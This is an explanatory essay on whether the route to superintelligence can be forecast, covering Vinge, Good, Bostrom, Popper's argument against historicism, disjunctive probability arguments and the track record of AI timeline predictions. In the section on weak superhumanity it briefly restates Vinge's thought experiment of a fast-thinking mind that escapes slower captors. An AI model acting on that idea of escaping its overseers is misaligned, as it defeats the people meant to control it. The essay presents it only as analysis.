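# Forecasting the route to a technological singularity, and reasoning about it with scenarios

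## The singularity, the routes to it, and what a scenario is

The technological singularity is a transition that some computer scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers expect to follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. They think today's models of human affairs will no longer apply after it. Many of them also say that no one can predict how it will happen, but some of them have written detailed stories of how it might, with specific technologies, an order of steps and sometimes dates.

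That combination looks odd and raises three questions. Can anyone predict the route to such an intelligence? If nobody can, what does a story about one route add to the claim that some route exists? Does it matter that the actors in these stories think like humans, when the real ones would be smarter?

### Where the idea comes from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 (Vinge, 1993). He traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published in 1958, von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". As Vinge pointed out, von Neumann seems to have been thinking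 of ordinary progress going very fast, and his remark doesn't require a mind better than a human one.

The statistician I. J. Good brought the idea of a better-than-human mind into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument applies to any machine that fits the definition, however it is built, but Good thought the designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

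Vinge added urgency and an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at roughly the pace of natural selection, but humans can run what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran the what-ifs faster still would open a gap as large as the one between humans and the lower animals. He borrowed "singularity" from mathematics, and in a talk twelve years later, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he explained that he meant a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where something becomes infinite.

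The usual word today for this kind of mind is superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term common with his 2014 book of that name. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review of the book, quotes his definition of a superintelligence as outdoing human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition sets a standard of performance without specifying how the mind works.

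### Three claims under one name

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" found in the literature. They include accelerating change, the inflexion point after which growth slows, and infinite progress in finite time, though few if any writers believe in a singularity in this last sense. Sandberg notes that even Vinge's essay mixes several of the meanings.

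The most useful sorting is older. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the idea a proper critical hearing. As Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, tells it, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge, thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on a mailing list. Bostrom was one of the thirteen. Bostrom's comment, *Singularity and Predictability* (1998), separates three claims:

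- **Verticality:** there is a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** there is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but that it was unclear which of them belonged to the definition of the singularity. If superintelligence arrived and progress went vertical, but people could still foresee a fair amount, we could say either that a singularity had occurred and Vinge was partly wrong about it, or that no singularity had occurred. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past one another.

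One of these claims can be true without the others. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but human designers would still have to solve enormous design problems, and he did not expect a singularity. He thought a singularity might still happen with superintelligence and no nanotechnology.

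Vinge replied that verticality was only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. His own position was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This is much milder than Bostrom's third claim. How much a human could foresee beyond the transition remains in dispute.

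Bostrom wrote of superhuman *artificial* intelligence, but Vinge's essay allows the greater mind to be a biologically improved human. Vinge's definition therefore includes a route to the singularity that doesn't require anyone to build a thinking machine.

### The routes

A route here means the set of technologies and the order of steps that would lead to superintelligence. Vinge listed four routes in 1993. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) also lists routes but groups them differently.

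| Kind of route | Vinge, 1993 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | Three separate paths: AI that borrows principles from the brain; AI from mathematical first principles; brute computing force, for example genetic algorithms |
| Copies of human brains | Not on the list | Whole brain emulation |
| Networks | Large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users | No separate path; better institutions appear as an aid to human enhancement |
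| Human-computer interfaces | Links so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent | Not on the list |
| Biology | Improvement of the natural human intellect | Genetic enhancement of people, who would then build superintelligent machines sooner |

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. The model is called an emulation, or em. In Bostrom's description, technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would extract a map of the connections between neurons, engineers would combine the map with models of how each type of neuron works, and a large computer would run the result. He thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

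Vinge and Bostrom had much the same outcome in mind, but their lists of routes agree on about half their entries. Bostrom split Vinge's single AI route into three because he cared how well the programmers would understand what they had made. The number of routes therefore depends on how finely a writer divides them.

Progress on one route can also help another. Bostrom expected that work on emulation would probably contribute to brain-inspired AI well before emulation itself succeeded. Vinge grouped the network and interface routes under the name Intelligence Amplification, and said that advances in AI would often help there and vice versa. A singularity might come about through a combination of the routes in the table, and people might disagree afterwards about which one had produced it.

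Vinge treated the number of routes as a further reason for confidence that the singularity would happen. In a disjunctive argument like this, an outcome is likely because any one of several routes would produce it. But his first three routes all depended on better computer hardware, and in a note to a later printing of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he added that the biological route did too, indirectly. Four routes that depend on the same trend justify less confidence than four independent routes would.

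As of October 2026, artificial intelligence is far ahead of the other routes. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable systems, report that AI already does part of their research. Forecasters still disagree by decades about when machines will match people in every area.

### What one might predict

"Superintelligence is coming" can hide several predictions, and a person may be in a position to make one of them and no other.

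Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In the open discussion of 1998, Hanson argued that timing was the real issue between Vinge and everybody else. Most thoughtful people will grant that if our descendants have a billion years, superhuman AI may well appear and its world may be very hard for us to picture. But Vinge proposed that the machines would appear within decades and remake the world within a few years after that.

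Vinge guessed that Intelligence Amplification would be a much easier route to the singularity than pure AI, but his essay's argument does not depend on that guess.

A forecast can also address the level of performance, meaning how well a system will do some class of tasks. In 2014, Bostrom cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% probability to human-level machine intelligence by 2050, defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could estimate when machines would reach that level without having any opinion about how they would work.

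The endpoint is the state of the world that a process leads to, whatever the steps. For example, Bostrom was reasonably confident in his 1998 comment that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonization, spreading through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that the world would tend to settle into one of a fairly small number of final states, depending on whose values the first superintelligence had.

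The two men were confident about different things. Vinge gave a window of dates, but in September 1998 he insisted that his two points left the form of the post-human environment entirely unspecified. Bostrom was willing to describe the end of the process, but in 2014 he said he had no strong opinion about the date and called the way there "shrouded in mystery". Both positions are coherent. A spectator at a chess game who knows when the hall closes can say what time the game will end by without knowing who will win, and a beginner playing a grandmaster can predict the result without predicting a single move.

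### Forecast, projection, scenario, fiction

The form of a statement about the future matters as much as the event it describes. For example, a writer can write about the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence in four different ways.

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. His phrase "I'll be surprised" states the probability loosely, but the claim can fail, and it will be clear by the end of 2030 whether it has.

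A trend projection extends a measured curve to estimate when it will reach a target. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the time computer hardware would need to match it, and asked how people might then create the software. Such a projection depends on both the target and the curve, and either can be uncertain. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 where a minority put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while another minority thought the shortfall might be as much as ten. If hardware power doubles every two years, that difference of seven orders of magnitude shifts the projected date by about 46 years, even if both groups agree on the curve.

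A scenario is a connected account of one way events could go, and it need not be the most likely one. Vinge sketched one in his replies of 1998. Two nation states run military programs to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that the first to succeed will win permanently. They spy on each other with increasingly good technology, the race speeds up, and in its last hours both sides take very large risks. Vinge attached no probability to this scenario, and he warned that his scenarios were not consistent with one another, which he said is natural for scenarios. A writer can seriously propose two contradictory scenarios because each claims only that something could happen, whereas two contradictory forecasts cannot both come true. Vinge valued scenarios partly as a guide to "symptoms to watch for". Such a symptom is usually called a signpost, an observation named in advance that would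 show which of several scenarios is unfolding.

Fiction does not even claim that its events could happen. In Vinge's "Slow Zone" stories, technical progress saturates within a few hundred years, superhuman intelligence never comes, and people look back on the present as the "era of failed dreams". He would not be mistaken if no Slow Zone exists. But he said he had built this universe as a playing field for trying out the different possibilities, so the border between fiction and scenario is not sharp, and the same author may move back and forth between them.

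The word "scenario" is also used more loosely. Bostrom called the singularity itself "one of the more likely scenarios", and Vinge agreed. They meant a broad outcome with a fair chance of happening, which many different stories would fit. A detailed story about two governments and a spying contest is much narrower, so their judgment of how likely the broad outcome is does not apply to it.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

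When an actor in a scenario is a superintelligence, the writer must decide what it is like. Vinge distinguished two cases, one of which he called *weak superhumanity*, a human-like mind that merely runs faster. He illustrated it with a person locked at home, with limited data access to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out.

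*Strong superhumanity* is a mind that is better in kind than a human mind. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he illustrated the difference with a dog. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce even one human insight if the dog's mind were sped up enormously. A millionfold speed-up would fit those thousand years into less than nine hours, but the mind would presumably still be a dog's. If a strongly superhuman mind is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, a person given unlimited time to think would still not arrive at its thoughts.

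Vinge believed that many speculations about superintelligence rest on the weak kind. That kind is easier to imagine, because a writer can work out what a fast human would do by taking a long time over it, as novelists do when they create quick-witted characters. The method has no obvious counterpart for strong superhumanity, but Vinge thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity had to come from thinking about the strong kind.

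By 1998 he still leaned towards the view that superhumans would be unknowable, but he found it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, and might sit on top of non-conscious machinery that correlated vast amounts of information. From outside, such a creature would seem a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. A writer could perhaps speak for the part that talks and decides, but would have to guess at everything the rest had worked out.

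## Can the route be known before it is taken?

In a 1983 article, ten years before the NASA essay, Vinge argued that a singularity was coming. As Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind disputes about AI's future, he was more certain that it would come than of the technical process that would bring it about. He thought the process "cannot yet be predicted" and was also "not important". A philosophical argument older than Vinge's article supports the claim that nobody can predict the process. Whether the process matters depends on how many different processes would lead to the same result, and on why we want to know.

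### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper spent much of his career attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws or rhythms from which we can read off its future course. Marx was one of his main targets. Popper condensed his case in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, goes through it step by step. The core is short:

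1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.

Popper went on to conclude that there can be no theoretical history to set beside theoretical physics, and that historicism collapses.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge shapes history. McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from what people then knew about farming and could not have known what they would later learn about producing more food. The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's reason was that if we knew today what we will only discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. He said he had given a formal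 proof elsewhere, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives its conclusion, that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Popper inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

Popper's argument is about predicting one's own future knowledge. A laboratory that has quietly found a new design may well be able to predict what its rivals will find in two years. This is consistent with his argument, because the knowledge already exists. His conclusion therefore applies to humanity as a whole, and some people may know more of the route than others.

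Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's argument is empty. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but we don't know now, then we lack it now by definition, and nothing follows about how much of it there will be. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

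Popper's argument applies only to the parts of a route that depend on undiscovered ideas. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine might need no new ideas, and Popper's logic can't rule that out. Someone who thinks a much larger version of a present-day system would be enough is claiming that the rest of the route needs none. This claim may be wrong, but the only way to criticise it is to examine the systems. The Mises Wire article concedes that unforeseen knowledge has changed history enormously and will probably continue to do so, which is a good empirical reason to expect that some parts of the route will depend on undiscovered ideas.

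There is also reason to expect later steps to be harder to foresee than earlier ones. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) treats invention as the combining of components, where each new technology can become a component of later ones. A forecaster looking several steps ahead therefore has to predict the technologies in between as well, while the number of available components keeps growing.

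### MacIntyre's wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes the hub, spokes and rim, then realises that his prediction can no longer come true, because he has just invented the wheel by describing it.

MacIntyre called this kind of event radical conceptual innovation. According to the summary of his book in The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, he counted it among four sources of systematic unpredictability in human affairs. The other three are that people cannot predict some of their own future actions, that social life resembles a game in which the players respond to one another, and that trivial accidents can have large effects. All four bear on the route to superintelligence. Even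 someone with perfect technical foresight wouldn't know which laboratory would run out of money or which government would step in.

*Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (MacIntyre, 1972) concluded that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that the subject matter of the social sciences lacks, so attempts to explain it scientifically are bound to fail. *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (Morrison, 1972) rejected this conclusion and pointed out that if MacIntyre were right, there could never be any social science. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre allowed for modest predictions and even regarded our ability to plan as essential to human flourishing.

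The wheel story works because describing a wheel intelligibly is most of what it takes to invent one. Many inventions aren't like that. As the Mises Wire article notes, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television, and could say what it would do, without understanding how to make a television set. Good likewise defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it would outperform. MacIntyre's argument therefore doesn't apply to the prediction that someone will build such a machine, only to the prediction that someone will build it by a particular method nobody has thought of yet, which is like predicting the wheel.

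Between these are predictions that are merely difficult. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that conceptual advances are even harder to predict than new technologies, and that most future developments may be ones we haven't imagined. A list of routes can't include those developments, so every list is probably too short.

### What the argument leaves open

Together, Popper and MacIntyre show that nobody can state the content of an undiscovered design, but forecasters can still predict much else.

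Popper exempted conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", which he thought typical of natural science. Unconditional predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, are possible only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system meets these conditions, but a modern society does not. He also distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which describe a particular stretch of history and may reverse when the conditions behind them change. He accepted that trends exist and are useful to observe, but denied that a trend alone can support an unconditional prediction.

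The argument does not apply to physical limits. We can say that no future computer will send a signal faster than light, because that limit holds for every design.

We can also know that some design exists without knowing what it is. The human brain shows that matter can be arranged to produce human-level intelligence. Whether it shows anything about intelligence beyond that level is less clear. Fisher and Severini report Bostrom's claim that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. This makes weak superhumanity, Vinge's term for a human-like mind that runs faster, look physically possible. Strong superhumanity has no known example, so the case for it has to rest on other evidence, such as the differences in intelligence between species.

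### Compute trends, rockets and brains

Three forecasting methods test how much we can foresee. The most successful projects the performance of AI systems from the computing power used to train them. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls with training computation according to a power law. The exponent was about 0.05, so ten times as much computation cut the loss by about 11 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

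This was a real prediction of performance, but it concerned a kind of system that OpenAI's engineers already knew how to build. A loss curve gives no information about the next kind of design, and forecasters need further evidence to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

Other projections follow a trend across many designs. Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware over several decades. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, argues that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but that new technologies take over from old ones quickly enough to keep overall growth exponential. On this view we can expect a successor to today's chips without knowing what it is. MacIntyre has no objection to that, but Popper does, because the expectation rests on a trend. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the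 trend might break early in the twenty-first century, with hardware improvement levelling off because people couldn't automate the design work needed for further progress.

Knowing more about the present doesn't always improve a forecast. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests statistical forecasts of whether particular capabilities would advance in a given year, with 2,393 predictions per model from 2005 to 2023. One model used four predictors from the past record of the frontier. Another used those four plus twenty indicators of the products on the market. In most years the larger model was worse at ranking capabilities by how likely they were to advance, and its higher-probability forecasts were overconfident.

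Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a different method, which he called exploratory engineering or theoretical applied science. An engineer describes a system that nobody can build yet, works out its behaviour from established physics or by simulation, and leaves generous margins wherever something is uncertain. If the system still works on paper, some system at least that good is possible. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, considers this arguably the best way to find out whether an imaginable technology is feasible.

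Rocketry shows how this goes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation in 1903:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed gained, $v_e$ the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ the mass at the start and $m_1$ the mass once the fuel is spent. Hydrogen burned with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, and reaching orbit takes a speed gain of about 9.4, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The rocket must therefore start out about eight and a half times as heavy as it finishes. That is demanding but plausible, and dropping empty stages makes it easier. The calculation is a strong reason to think spaceflight is possible, but it doesn't show how to build the pumps.

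This method is harder to apply to superintelligence. An engineer can calculate thrust from a rocket's design, but there is no established theory for calculating how intelligent a proposed mind would be. Speed is the main exception, which again favours weak superhumanity. Bostrom grants that the method won't always settle whether a technology is feasible. He adds that researchers might also use it to study possible pathways to a technology, but showing that a pathway is possible doesn't show that anyone will follow it.

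In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Bostrom could say much more about the steps, because emulation copies something that already exists. Each stage, from scanning the brain to running the model, has measurable requirements, such as microscope resolution and computer memory, that can be compared with what current equipment provides. The roadmap contrasts this with artificial intelligence, which has no clear measure of how far off success is. Engineers also don't need to know how a brain produces thought, provided they know how its parts behave.

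Even so, the roadmap has a large gap, because nobody knows how finely the model must represent the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates run from about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a network of spiking neurons to about 10<sup>25</sup> for a model that includes the cells' metabolism. This spread is as large as the disagreement at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described, so it shifts the projected date by as much. Artificial intelligence has also overtaken emulation, even though emulation has the clearest list of steps, so a well-described route isn't necessarily the one that reaches the singularity first.

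### Many routes to one outcome

It is possible to argue, as Vinge did, that one of the routes will work without knowing which. The philosopher David Chalmers made a more careful version of this argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead to superintelligence. He gave two main, independent reasons to expect human-level AI, neither of which commits him to a method. The first is that the brain is a machine, which we'll eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

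Chalmers argued that getting from human-level AI to something better requires an extendible method, one that people or machines can improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. He didn't think brain emulation was obviously extendible, because a perfect copy of a human brain is only as clever as the original. Some routes to human-level intelligence may therefore not lead to superintelligence, and anyone counting routes should say which of the two they mean.

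Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at an institute concerned with AI risk, made the disjunctive argument explicit in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They focused on outcomes that can come about in several ways rather than on a detailed story of how AI would arrive. They compared an intelligence explosion to two such outcomes, the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets.

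The arithmetic can make such an argument look very strong. Suppose there are four routes, each with a 0.3 probability of success, and that they succeed or fail independently. The probability that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.76, even though each route on its own will probably fail.

Now suppose that one obstacle would block all four routes, and that it exists with a probability of 0.4. If it doesn't exist, each route succeeds with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others. Each route taken alone still has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But the probability that at least one succeeds is now 0.6 × (1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup>), which is only 0.56. The difference grows as the list gets longer:

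| Number of routes | At least one succeeds, routes independent | At least one succeeds, shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

A long enough list of independent routes brings the total probability as close to 1 as we like, but the shared obstacle keeps it at or below 0.6 however many routes there are.

If the routes are independent and one fails, the chance that at least one of the other three succeeds stays at 0.66. If they may share an obstacle, the failure is evidence that the obstacle exists, and that chance falls from 0.53 to 0.38.

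So anyone making a good disjunctive argument has to identify what could block several routes at once. Vinge thought we might never see a singularity if single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, because hardware might then never catch up. Chalmers qualified his conclusion with "absent defeaters". His defeaters include a lack of interest in building such systems, deliberate prevention, and disasters, and a worldwide disaster would probably stop every route.

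Other obstacles would block only some routes. Fisher and Severini discuss philosophers such as John Searle who hold that intelligence is inherently biological. If these philosophers are right, artificial intelligence in their sense is impossible, but biological brains could still be improved, so Vinge's biological route would remain open even if his others were closed.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) acknowledges that a sceptic's job is harder than it may seem. To prove that a technology won't come, a sceptic has to rule out every possible configuration of it, including those nobody has imagined, rather than show that one will fail. The paper still reaches its very low figure by multiplying the probabilities of a series of events that it takes to be necessary whatever the configuration. The disagreement with the optimists is largely about whether those events are all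 necessary, since an event that only some routes need shouldn't be included in the multiplication.

### Predicting without a route

Some people conclude from all this that we should stop trying to predict. Bostrom cites the example of Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who argued in a paper on nanotechnology and society that preparing for the future takes knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom replies that all four rely on prediction. Experience is useful only if past lessons will apply to future situations, and we need some idea of what is coming to judge which institutions will be resilient.

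His reply shows that we can't do without prediction, but not that we need to predict particular technologies, which is probably what Crow and Sarewitz most wanted to deny. His stronger point is that predictability comes in degrees. Even ruling out a single scenario is a form of prediction, and so is having grounds to think one possibility more likely than another.

The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom imagines a traveller whose position is very hard to predict one hour into her journey but easy to predict after five hours, because by then she will have reached her destination. This example depends on our knowing where she is going. If we knew only that she had left home, her position would become harder to predict with every hour. To forecast the endpoint of technological development, we therefore need some reason to expect a particular endpoint.

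Bostrom's candidate is the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour affects which parts fill first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring.

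Bostrom's conjecture has the conditional form that Popper allowed, and it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to reach, or people might never develop a technology that they could have. Vinge made the bolder claim that if the singularity can happen it will, because the competitive advantage of each advance is so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Bostrom sets no date, and he warns that how people will use a capability is often harder to predict than the capability itself.

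### When the route matters

Hanson went further than anyone in treating the route as unimportant. His short reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, which a later post reprints as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, didn't dispute that AI might arrive in several ways. But he thought its timing and likelihood were mostly irrelevant to their worry that our successors might be much more capable than we are and might not share our values. He argued that rates of change have increased through history, so each generation sees more change in capacities and values during its lifetime, and that the resulting conflict between generations doesn't depend much on whether our descendants are machines or biological.

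But Hanson's assessment of the remedy does depend on the route. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the first AI to have a transparent design with clearly specified goals. Hanson observed that this requires transparent AI to be early and efficient. It also requires either that every team use good values or that the first successful team use them and stop all the others. He doubted this was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would take.

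The post that reprints Hanson's reply also disagrees with him about the problem. It points out that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant wouldn't tell us how to treat it, so someone has to show that AI systems would resemble descendants in the ways that matter. A commenter adds that Hanson's reasoning suits emulations better than other AI, since an emulation of a person already has human values and other systems would have to acquire them. If so, the route affects the endpoint, and Vinge was wrong to call the process unimportant. One can be confident that superintelligence will come and still have no idea which precautions will be useful.

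### Rival histories of technology

Fisher and Severini argue that the probabilities people assign to routes and obstacles come less from technical knowledge than from beliefs about how technology has changed in the past. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think that continued development of AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They put Vinge among the strong transformationalists because he treated the change as inevitable, and Bostrom among the weak ones because he says it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. They trace the dispute to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technological growth is exponential or will slow down.

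One view is that expert surveys don't settle whether the route can be known in advance. Bostrom relied on them in his 2014 book, but about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the polls, and only 31 percent of those asked in the more recent survey replied. People who already take human-level AI seriously may be the most likely to answer questions about it.

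The longest-running quarrel in this field is between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster who fits S-curves to historical data. Modis holds that what looks like exponential growth in human progress is the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. It is hard to tell who is right while the growth is still under way, because an S-curve and an exponential start out almost the same. At a tenth of its ceiling, a standard S-curve is only 10 percent below the exponential it has been following, a gap that noisy data can easily hide.

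Fisher and Severini fault both sides for forcing very different processes into one model. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, though he called the figure notional. About 92 percent of people in the United States now use the internet. Against the transformationalists, who would expect research productivity to grow, they cite economic research suggesting that it may halve about every 13 years.

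They conclude that the answers to their three questions are not open to scientific proof. This is fair if proof means certainty in advance, but it understates how much we can learn from evidence. Each year that a curve keeps rising rules out some of the lower levels at which it might have flattened, while a slowdown makes exponential growth less likely.

Their diagnosis fits the disjunctive argument well, because how probable a shared obstacle seems depends largely on one's view of history. Suppose again that there are four routes, each with a probability of 0.5 if nothing blocks them all. A transformationalist who gives the shared obstacle a probability of 0.1 gets a total of 0.84, while a sceptic who sees diminishing returns everywhere and gives it 0.8 gets 0.19. Adding more routes could raise these totals only to 0.9 and 0.2.

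## How predictions of the route have fared

The disagreement between transformationalists and sceptics depends on how people read the history of technology, but the record of predictions is easier to check. Since the 1950s, people have published predictions about when thinking machines would arrive, how they would be built and what would follow. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and several researchers have checked how many predictions were right. The results depend heavily on what people were trying to predict.

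### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions about AI that two other researchers had gathered from the literature from 1950 onwards. Ninety-five of them gave a date for a machine of roughly human ability, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which the probability reached 50 percent, or the median estimate from a panel of experts. A few predictions were for AI weaker or stronger than human level, and he left their dates unadjusted because there were about as many of each kind.

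Predicted dates for AI are often fifty years apart, and later predictors agree with one another no more than earlier ones did. The one clear pattern is that more than a third of predictors expected AI 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing, whenever that was. A cynical explanation is that this is soon enough to make their work sound important but too far off for them to be proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the expected death, so that theory is probably false.

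Fifteen of the dates had already passed by 2012, and those predictions had clustered the same number of years ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that recent predictors were repeating old mistakes. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date came before then, so the failures were bound to be mostly short-range. Many of the other dates fall in the 2020s and 2030s, and Vinge's own window runs to the end of 2030. The habit of saying "about twenty years" suggests that predictors weren't all working from the same evidence, but it doesn't show that the latest of them are wrong.

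Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from laypeople's, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, repeated the claim. It rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read that as the same thing. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a layperson. I. J. Good, Kurzweil and three others turned up in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied a rough recount:

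| Group | Put AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Put AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictors | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although the data are very sparse. The people trying to build a machine with general, human-like abilities are the most optimistic. They may know something the others don't, or optimists may be more likely to choose that career. We can't tell which from the recount, because it compares the groups' predictions with one another and not with the true date.

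Armstrong and Sotala had a separate reason to expect poor forecasts, which the error does not affect. Research on expert judgement, much of it by the psychologist James Shanteau, suggests that performance depends more on the task than on the expert. Experts tend to do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. An AI researcher who predicts human-level AI for 2040 is judging a unique event involving a machine nobody has seen, and will find out only once, decades later, whether the prediction was right.

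Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that will succeed with enough effort and money, and managers are often quite good at estimating how long it takes, at least for projects they aren't working on themselves. Insight requires an idea nobody has had yet. Nobody knows how to predict when the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, will be proved, and in that case we at least know what the problem is. This is Popper's argument applied to a single project instead of all of history. Many predictors assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, which treats the whole problem as grind. Armstrong and Sotala complained that these predictors seldom argued for that assumption, and thought Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation roadmap was one of the few exceptions.

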